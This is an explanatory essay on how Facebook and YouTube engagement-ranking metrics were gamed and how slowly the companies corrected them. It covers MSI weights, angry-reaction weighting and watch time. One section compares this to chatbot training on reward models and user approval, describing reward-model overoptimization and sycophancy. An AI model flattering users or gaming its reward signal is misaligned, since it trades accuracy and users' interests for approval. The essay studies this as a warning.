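# Social media engagement ranking as a precedent for metric gaming that is detected but not corrected

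## How do platforms rank content, and when is a metric being gamed?

Facebook, YouTube and most other large social media services use a ranking system, or recommender, to decide what each person sees. This software scores candidate posts or videos for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Most of these systems score by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded activity such as clicks, comments, shares, sessions and time spent. The results appear in Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts shown when the app opens, and on YouTube's home page and in the column of suggestions beside the current video.

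Companies want revenue, users who keep coming back and, to varying degrees, some benefit to the public, but these goals don't help software choose which of two posts to show a user at a given moment. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives this as the reason engagement became the core of nearly every recommender. The company learns almost immediately whether and how a user reacted to each post, and it can train a model on that data.

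### One feed request

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes what happens in the second or so after a user opens the app. The system gathers posts that friends, groups and followed pages have shared since the last login. It adds older posts the user never reached and posts the user has seen that friends have since started discussing. After some checks for harmful content, a lightweight model cuts these candidates from more than a thousand to about 500. Larger neural networks then estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each remaining post, among other actions. The system combines these estimates into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. Finally, it applies variety rules so that the user does not get several videos in a row.

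The combining step is a weighted sum:

$$s(c) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(c)$$

Here $p_i(c)$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $i$ on candidate $c$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that action. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A quarrel about a local election has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 and ranks first. If a comment had a weight of 2 instead, the photo would rank first, with 0.11 against 0.07, even though nothing about the user or the posts had changed.

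Real systems add to this sum. Facebook's goal from 2018, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was a weighted count of likes, comments, shares and similar acts, and its formula also accounted for how close the user was to the poster. YouTube's main goal from 2012 was watch time, the minutes of video viewed, so its system predicted how long a user would watch. Full ranking formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The basic method is still in use. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same weighted sum for Instagram's feed, and *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same sequence of retrieval, prediction and weighting.

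### How changes reach users

Platforms can estimate the probabilities from data on past behaviour, but that data can't determine how many likes a comment is worth. Chen and colleagues report that Instagram uses an automated procedure to adjust the weights on live traffic to raise a few "north-star" metrics, the numbers the company most wants to move. People then choose the north-star metrics rather than the weights.

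Engineers also propose their own changes, which the company tests with an A/B test. It gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of a control group. In the Instagram experiments, each version got 3% of traffic and the comparison covered seven days. The company then decides whether to release the change to everyone, which is called the launch decision. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), from Netflix, lists several candidate rules for this decision. The simplest is to launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in the chosen metric.

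The chosen metric is often a substitute for the north star, because the north star barely moves in a short test. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes this problem at ShareChat, a short-video platform, and Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies when Netflix should trust the substitute and when it should trust the north star. Instagram's team judged most of its changes on sessions, as the best available stand-in for daily users. In its direct comparisons, versions differed by at most about 0.05% on sessions, with a margin of error of about 0.02%, so a launch can depend on very small differences. A change can also improve one metric and worsen another, and these companies don't only maximize time spent. Instagram released one new term that reduced time spent by 0.118% because it raised a measure of users' interest in posts from accounts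 they do not follow.

"Maximizing engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company's headline goals, a team's goals over 6 to 12 months, the metrics in a one-to-two-week launch test, and the terms of the ranking formula. So a platform may report daily users to its board, review launches on sessions, and reward comments in its formula. For team goals, companies often measure long-run effects with a holdout, a random group of users kept on an old version for months.

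Tests of this kind miss some effects. Facebook found that more notifications raised engagement in the short term and lowered it over a year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and companies can run few experiments that long. Other effects don't show up in a test of any length. If a change makes politics angrier, it does so for the control group too, so the comparison shows no difference. A test that randomizes viewers also shows little about how creators will behave once the change reaches everybody.

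### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an organisation optimizes in place of its actual goal. Metric gaming occurs when the proxy rises in ways that do not serve the goal, or that damage it. The usual warning is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording dates from the 1990s, but the British economist Charles Goodhart first made the point in 1975, about monetary policy. In his version, a statistical regularity will tend "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", an idea he later applied to the European Central Bank (Goodhart, 2006).

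Taken literally, the law is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between the two. To model optimization they keep only the cases in which $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, raise the threshold, and ask what happens to $G$. There are four possible outcomes:

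| Outcome | What happens as the proxy rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

Much depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, then for large $m$

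$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the variances of $G$ and $\xi$, and $c$ is their covariance. With no covariance and a goal three times as variable as the discrepancy, three quarters of each further point on the metric is real. That is the benign case. The picture reverses in the pair's other example, where extreme discrepancies are common and tend to occur where the goal is low. There almost everything with a very high score got it from the discrepancy, and selecting harder pushes the expected goal towards zero.

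The posts with the most predicted comments may be the ones most worth discussing or the ones that provoke people, and a platform has to test which is true of its feed. Early tests may not settle the question. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, points out that a proxy can look sound under weak optimization and fail only when stronger optimization reaches cases unlike those where the proxy correlated with the goal. A metric that worked when the ranking models were crude may therefore fail once they improve.

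### The model, the creators and the company

Gaming can enter through the model, through the creators who adapt to it, or through the company that sets the target.

A predictive model learns whatever patterns in past behaviour precede a click. Narayanan's example is an online advertisement with a picture of earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that if 0.1% click on this one, perhaps from morbid curiosity, the system records a success. The people who recoil and leave the page do not count against it. This can happen without anyone intending to disgust the public, because the system repeatedly tries variants and keeps those that score higher, whether or not the higher score serves the metric's original purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied AI models optimized against an imperfect proxy and observed over-optimization even though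 the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively.

Some creators deliberately exploit engagement ranking. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. Cunningham and colleagues report that their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement. Established publishers adapted too. In a passage on Fox News, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes a former social media producer who recalled posting divisive content on purpose because it brought in comments.

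The company's part is easier to overlook because it looks like ordinary management. The company sets the ranking weights (in 2018, Facebook's favoured comments and reshares heavily over likes) and judges teams by the metric. A team that has to raise sessions will choose changes that raise them, and it may do so in good faith. The engineers know the risk. Chen and colleagues prefer sessions partly because simply reordering posts inflates them less easily than other metrics.

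These routes need different repairs. If a platform removes the copied pages, it still has the ranking weights that made them profitable. If it changes the weights, creators can adapt to the new ones, and the launch rule that the old weights passed is still in place.

### Detection and correction

A problem is detected when people who can act on it have evidence of it. For a private company, there are usually two detection dates, one internal and one public. In a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" on 6 May 2018, a Facebook employee answered "Probably" and argued that ranking increased use of the site but cheapened friendship and let bad content travel farther. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress internal company records in 2021. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), on the news site Gizmodo, made the presentation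 public in 2022, about four years after it was given.

The same presentation is a reason to be cautious about the earlier date. Colleagues disagreed with it in the comments, and one employee's argument doesn't show that anyone who could change the formula had evidence of the problem. A stronger case for internal detection would need a measurement and a sign that it reached the people in charge.

Correction is a change that removes the cause of the gaming. Deleting an offending post does not qualify, because the ranking system still rewards the next one. A correction is partial if it covers only some content, users or countries, or if the company later undoes it. For example, one document that Cameron and colleagues list is the announcement of a ranking experiment against inflammatory content and misinformation in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Even if it worked well there,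 it was at most a partial correction, because it did not cover the rest of the world. A full correction would mean that the metric no longer rewarded the harmful behavior anywhere, and did not reward an equivalent behavior instead.

### Tuning an AI model on approval

Developers of AI chatbots optimize a proxy as well. They begin with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and train it further on examples of good answers. In the standard method, human raters then compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. From these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score $r$. It usually assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

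$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that a wider gap in score means a surer preference. Reinforcement learning follows: the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model is a proxy for quality and can go wrong like any other proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may come to score length itself, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. The same can happen with agreement. Raters often like answers that confirm what they think, so training produces sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

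Chatbot training can also use signals from live use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update, describes training on several weighted reward signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a release, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and looks at those ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Much as with a feed, a weighted set of signals shapes the product, and a short test of user response helps decide whether it launches. One difference is that a feed selects from what other people have posted, and creators adapt their posts to the ranking, while reinforcement learning changes what the chatbot itself writes.

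Some people hold that approval gaming in AI is manageable because users and developers will notice it once a product is in use, and developers will correct it before the stakes rise. OpenAI expressed a version of this view when it wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems and that it would keep moving quickly to fix them. Social media offers a way to test this idea, because platforms measured their users constantly and ranking formulas are easy to change. At Instagram today, engineers can add a new term in hours and remove it just as fast. Concerns also arose early, with Facebook employees questioning ranking in writing by May 2018, only months after the company adopted MSI.

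## What did Facebook learn about its News Feed ranking, and what did it change?

More than a year before Facebook adopted MSI, its researchers found that its recommendations were helping extremist groups grow. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. Most of those groups were private or secret, and a few hyperactive users had an outsized influence in them. She attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

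That figure shows how people joined. Some of them would have found the groups anyway, through a search or a friend, and the Journal gave no comparable figure for gardening or football groups. If recommendations accounted for about 64% of joins there too, the tools did not promote extremist groups in particular, though they still brought those groups most of their new members. Other employees told the reporters that the problem extended beyond Germany and beyond groups. Facebook would not say what it had done about Lee's finding. In February 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarizing.

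### The proposals of 2017 and 2018

Two groups of staff looked for remedies over the next two years. Common Ground, a task force drawn from across the company, worked on polarization directly. The integrity teams, whose job was to reduce misinformation, abuse and similar harms, came to the problem through their work on spam and fake news. In 2018 one team told senior executives that, without a change, Facebook would feed users "more and more divisive content in an effort to gain user attention".

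Common Ground's ideas were fairly mild. One was to let moderators move an argument into a temporary subgroup if, say, two members of a parenting group fought about vaccines. Another was to recommend a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. The team ruled out products that tried to change anyone's beliefs. In mid-2018, it warned that some of its proposals might lower engagement and called them "antigrowth".

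Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, took over Facebook's News Feed integrity team in January 2017. He wanted to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive accounts disproportionately favoured, and the plan to do so, called Sparing Sharing, is the integrity teams' best-documented proposal. A ranking system that learns from recorded actions gets a hundred times as many signals from a user who reacts to 1,500 posts as from one who reacts to 15. Facebook's data scientists found that the hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average. Some were on the site up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

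Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected. He asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to sell cookies, according to people who heard him. Kaplan told the Journal he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change with its weighting cut by 80%. Uribe left Facebook within the year.

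Facebook dropped a proposed system for classifying hyperpolarized content because its policy team objected, but it did adopt penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. In September 2018, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving from "societal good to individual value". The Common Ground team later disbanded.

Facebook disputed the Journal's account the next day. Rosen (2020), the company's vice president for integrity, wrote in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that the story had used a couple of rejected ideas to imply that nobody cared. He listed steps the company had taken over three years, including reducing clickbait, down-ranking posts that fact-checkers rated false, and no longer recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules. He has a point about the overall impression. The Wall Street Journal corrected its podcast on the story, *Facebook Officials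 Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), because an earlier version had wrongly said that executives took no steps. But the first item on Rosen's list was the 2018 change to News Feed, and by May 2020 Facebook's own data scientists had been warning about that change for about a year and a half.

### The move to meaningful social interactions

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that News Feed would show people more from friends, family and groups, and less professionally made content. It gave wellbeing as the reason. The month before, in *Hard Questions* (2017), the company had reviewed research on social media and mental health and said it wanted to be a place for meaningful interactions. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, telling users he expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall.

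Internally, Facebook had another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and original posts from ordinary users had been declining for years. Staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz that drew on the records Frances Haugen had copied. Staff never established why the numbers had dropped, though they suspected that video was crowding out posts from friends. The two motives are compatible. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" to users and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

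*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz on the same records, quotes a note of 21 December 2017 in which staff said they had little over a month to decide how much a comment should be worth relative to a like. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also reviewed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many more original posts their writers then produced. A comment was therefore valued partly for keeping people posting.

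On the resulting scale for the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A comment, message or reshare was worth 30 if it was "significant", meaning that it had at least five distinct tokens (roughly, words) or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number for how close the two users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

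The scale gave a long insult the same score as a long condolence. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to CNN that the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman answered that MSI was based on a "significant amount of internal and external research" and that the company had run three tests of the scale before launch. She also said MSI was not a "sea change", since ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

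Facebook used MSI both to measure the change's success and to rank posts, so the many retellings that treat these points as the ranking formula are only partly right. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a system for measuring success, and the 2017 note gave them as weights for the metric. A metric counts interactions after they happen, whereas a ranking formula has to predict them. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note about a later test, staff treat one part of MSI as a model with a value in ranking, and also list MSI among the "core growth metrics" for judging the test. Later reporting places the five-to-one ratio for reactions inside the ranking algorithm itself. The invented example below assumes that the formula also valued a comment at exactly 30 likes.

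| | Friend's photo | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score if a comment is worth 1 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Score if a comment is worth 30 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, the photo easily outscores the provocative post. With a comment weighted at 30, the provocative post scores two and a half times as much as the photo. It moves ahead once a comment is worth more than five likes. Because 30 is far above that threshold, modest adjustments to the weight would not have changed the order of these two posts.

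The closeness multiplier gave some protection against fights among strangers, but less against fights inside a group or a circle of friends. If the comments on the provocative post would come from strangers, its score falls to 0.3 × 1.25, or about 0.38, and the photo ranks first again. If they would come from members of the viewer's own group, the multiplier is 0.5, the score is about 0.63, and the provocative post stays first.

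### What staff found after the launch

By the company's usual measures, MSI worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Gains in revenue and in time spent looking at the feed were also attributed to MSI in a November 2019 research note described by Metz. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but both accounts could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on the site. According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances.

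Staff quickly noticed where the company was losing users because of MSI. In April 2018 they found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. They worked out that they could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a mix of the two.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly through the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. This is weak evidence about anger in particular, because users who missed the videos and news stories could have given the same answer.

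In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was going viral. He cited BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Articles on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

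Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Other sites lost much more, including Breitbart (46%) and the local news site Topix (53%). Still, the post he complained about had done well, and Facebook's staff thought the complaint worth checking. In November 2018 a researcher examined links to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't prove that anger caused the clicks, since a contested subject may attract both, but the distinction hardly matters to a publisher deciding what to write next. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

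Political parties had adapted as well. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what parties in several European countries had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

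These estimates come from people with a motive to blame someone else for their own campaigns, and nobody outside the party appears to have counted the Polish posts. But the parties were admitting to conduct that reflects badly on them, and they gave similar accounts in countries with very different politics. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that professionals believed the ranking rewarded attacks and acted on that belief. They are weaker evidence of what ordinary users wrote or came to think.

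Facebook mostly responded to a broader charge. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No", its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal, noting that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff in autumn 2021, repeated this argument and added that polarization had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. Both statements can be true without contradicting the narrower finding that MSI rewarded hostile posts in news and politics. The memo nearly conceded part of that finding when it said users were now more likely to come across posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) responded to the newspaper's series, which also covered Instagram's research on teenagers, and called the allegation about how Facebook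 treated its own research "just plain false".

Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of News Feed ranking, said that any optimization gets exploited in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to find the exploits and mitigate them. Facebook also pointed to its tools for removing hate speech and limiting its reach, and said hate speech made up about 0.05% of what people saw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported an internal estimate from the leaked documents that the company was removing less than 5% of all hate speech on the site. Both figures could be true, because hate speech could be rare in the feed and still mostly escape removal. But the estimate suggests that Facebook could not rely on moderators to fix the problems its ranking system caused.

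### Reshares and downstream MSI

The integrity team came to suspect reshares. Researchers had found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. The proposal relied on the observation that a post many steps from its source was more likely to be bad, so nobody had to judge whether a post was true.

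Staff then focused on a component of the ranking system called downstream MSI. While the rest of the formula estimated how the viewer would respond to a post, downstream MSI estimated how much people further down a chain of reshares would comment on and share it, and raised the post's position accordingly. In another invented case, a viewer's own likely responses to a political rumour are worth 0.30 points, less than the 0.50 of the friend's photo above. But there is a 2% chance that the viewer reshares the rumour, which would set off interactions worth 40 points among other people. That adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.80, which is most of the rumour's new total of 1.10 and moves it above the photo.

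In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health information cut the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend it to everything else. At the time, Facebook was also making similar changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

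Her April 2020 memo on the briefing is the clearest evidence that the finding reached the top of the company. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote. She added that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The memo is one participant's summary of the meeting, though she wrote it at the time and for colleagues who had to act on it.

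The condition was hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, and the change was meant to stop rewarding posts for provoking them. A version that worked well might therefore lower MSI. Oddly, MSI still had this standing in 2020, even though the ranking team had concluded in early 2019 that optimizing for it was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

Restricting the correction to civic and health posts created another weakness, which staff discuss in the note on the Big Levers experiment. Software had to recognize civic posts to exempt them from downstream MSI, but Facebook's classifier missed a lot of them in many of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence. The correction was therefore likely to be least effective in the countries that needed it most. The team proposed dropping downstream MSI for all content in most of the top-tier at-risk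 countries, excluding the United States. It would compare this with two other measures, slowing fast-moving reshare chains and demoting posts two or more reshares from their source. The test would run for a month on 4% of users, with a quarter of them as a control group. One staff member noted that Facebook had already launched the demotion by reshare depth in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory content. Even so, the team designed all three measures for use in a crisis.

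### The angry reaction

Before the 2018 change, Facebook staff planned to make each reaction emoji worth five likes. One employee asked, "to play devil's advocate", whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts, and also saw a risk of more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post report of October 2021, says that the company's data scientists confirmed these predictions in 2019, finding that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

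Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018, according to The Week, and later to 1.5. In Metz's account, all reactions still had the same weight in December 2019, and by January 2020 the company had decided to lower them all equally, so the early cuts probably did not target anger in particular. In July 2020 staff proposed to stop counting angry reactions altogether. They had also considered a weight of 0.5 and asked the communications department which number was "more externally defendable". Facebook chose zero and scheduled the change for about 1 October 2020.

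The same revision stopped deleted and single-character comments from counting towards MSI. Cameron and colleagues also list a leaked plan to filter out bullying, so bullying comments had presumably counted as "meaningful" interactions until then.

Facebook's data scientists reported that after the angry reaction's weight was cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab. If so, this correction avoided the loss of activity that had made others so hard to launch. Larger corrections might still have reduced activity, because comments and reshares made up most of what MSI rewarded and angry reactions only a small part.

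Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected to the whole story because angry reactions were such a small part of the total. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, and both reactions had the extra weight, so overall the formula promoted affection about 25 times as much as anger. This is a fair correction to any claim that Facebook simply boosted rage. But ranking compares individual posts, so the totals are weak evidence about its effects. A false story with 1,000 angry reactions gets the same lift as a wedding album with 1,000 loves, however many wedding albums there are, and the researchers had found that false and toxic posts were concentrated among those that made people angry.

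Staff also learned from the episode that demoting a post after scoring it was a poor substitute for changing how it was scored. When Facebook's systems flagged a post as probably harmful, they could cut its score in half, which pushed most posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and these stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote. Asked about the angry reaction, Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including content with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could reduce that content's distribution.

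### The 2020 election and political content

Facebook went much further around the US presidential election of 3 November 2020. Its several dozen "break glass" measures were emergency settings meant to slow the spread of dangerous posts until reviewers could look at them. One limited the spread of live videos that Facebook's systems predicted might be about the election. Another ended recommendations of civic and political groups. Four years earlier, Lee had linked this kind of feature to people joining extremist groups. Around the time of the election, the company was also testing a model trained on users' judgements of whether posts were bad for the world.

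Hours after the polls closed in November 2020, supporters of Donald Trump began gathering on Facebook under the slogan "Stop the Steal". *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (Michigan Public, 2021) quotes a 2021 internal report in which staff recalled "angry vitriol and a slew of conspiracy theories" building up after the vote. Facebook still rolled back many of its measures after 6 November, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 6 January 2021, a crowd attacked the Capitol.

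In its memo to staff, Facebook defended withdrawing the measures. It argued that they were blunt, like closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood, and that they had suppressed many ordinary posts, including some unrelated to the election. Facebook said it lifted them only after careful analysis of its data showed that conditions were more normal, kept some until February 2021, and permanently stopped recommending political groups. It blamed the attack on the people who carried it out and those who encouraged them.

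The measures did harm innocent posts, and an emergency setting has to end at some point. But the claim about normal conditions is harder to believe, because the company was relaxing its measures days after a disputed vote, and its own staff later described what was growing at the time. Facebook clearly had working controls over the spread of political content and could apply them across the United States within weeks when it chose to, though none of this shows that keeping the measures in place would have prevented the attack.

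A more lasting change came in August 2021, 16 months after Stepanov's briefing. Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content, as part of a broader effort to show people less politics. This addressed the central complaint about MSI, but only for political content. Backstrom told the Journal that the company now felt the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive categories such as politics. User surveys and criticism of the platform's part in the protests that led to the Capitol riot had also pushed the company toward the change.

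In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, undid much of the correction of 2021. It announced that it would bring political content back into people's feeds and treat such posts from accounts they follow more like any other content, using signals such as likes and views to rank them. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and with it the down-ranking of posts that checkers had found false, a measure Rosen had cited in the company's defence. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* recalls that the company had praised the programme in May 2020, when it said that 95% of people who saw a misinformation warning chose not to view the post. Meta presented the new policy as a return to free expression and a response to users who wanted more politics.

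### How long the corrections took

The table below measures each delay from the earliest internal finding that has become public to the first known change that dealt with part of the problem. The last column shows a range where a source gives only a year or a season. The actual delays may be longer if there were older findings that aren't public, or shorter if there were earlier fixes that aren't public.

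The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. The weight on angry reactions reached zero almost three years after the employee's question in late 2017, but a question is not yet evidence. For outrage, the wider tests came 33 months after the November 2018 memo and 16 months after April 2020, the earliest point at which Zuckerberg demonstrably had the proposal. By then, the first partial correction was already in place. The last row, on daily use in India, is included for comparison as a case in which MSI hurt the company's own numbers.

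| Problem | First internal detection | First partial correction | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations bring members to extremist groups | 2016 presentation | Limits on which groups Facebook recommends, some time between May 2017 and February 2020 | 5–49 |
| Hyperactive users have outsized influence on ranking | First half of 2017 | Sparing Sharing, at a fifth of its proposed weight; no public date | Unknown |
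| MSI rewards outrage in news and politics | November 2018 memo | Downstream MSI removed for civic and health posts, spring 2020 | 16–18 |
| Reshare chains spread false and harmful posts | April 2019 memo | The same change, spring 2020 | 11–13 |
| Angry reactions lift misinformation and toxic posts | 2019 analysis | Lower weight for all reaction emojis, decided by January 2020; angry alone set to zero about October 2020 | Up to 12 (9–21 until zero) |
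| *For comparison:* MSI reduces daily Android use in India | April 2018 | Mix of MSI and more video chosen for 11 countries, by the end of September 2018 | About 5 |

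## What did YouTube learn about its recommendations, and what did it change?

In 2012 YouTube saw that creators were gaming its main ranking metric, replaced the metric, and accepted a large drop in the old one. Facebook later found it very hard to do the same. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director, had taken over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the system ranked videos to produce as many views as possible. He described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone searching for a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would give up and try another video, and the system would count each disappointing video as a view.

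In mid-March 2012 YouTube made watch time the leading signal instead. The company's announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had flicked past it. Daily views fell about 20% in one day. Creators called Goodrow to say the site was broken, and one who had left his job to make misleading videos said he could no longer pay his mortgage. But just as many people visited as before, and they watched for longer.

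YouTube made the correction within about 14 months of Goodrow's arrival. He openly said that it also suited the business, because longer viewing gives YouTube more chances to show advertisements. The company gave up a metric that looked good in public for one that was closer to its revenue, so the episode is weak evidence that it would make a correction that cost it money.

### What watch time rewards

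In August 2012 YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, and that it took more viewing as a sign of happier viewers. Some creators had already begun making their videos shorter so that people would finish them, and others longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that changing the length would not necessarily help.

The weak point was the assumption that more viewing meant happier viewers. Watch time penalizes videos that people abandon in disappointment, but not videos that mislead people and keep them watching. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, argued that the metric favours videos claiming the rest of the media is lying, since people who believe them spend less time elsewhere and more on YouTube. Thomas (2019), in *Was this Google Executive deeply misinformed or lying*, endorses his argument. The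 mechanism is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how often the system worked that way.

Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin published the training method in 2016 in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. A candidate network first narrows the field, much as in Facebook's feed, and a scoring network then rates each remaining video. The score is generally a simple function of the expected watch time each time a video's thumbnail is shown to a user.

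The scoring network uses a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinarily, a model trained on $N$ impressions, of which $k$ led to a click, would learn average odds of a click of $k/(N-k)$. The engineers instead gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the time $T_i$ that the user then spent watching, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. The odds become

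$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}{N-k} = \frac{E[T]}{1-P} \approx E[T]\,(1+P) \approx E[T]$$

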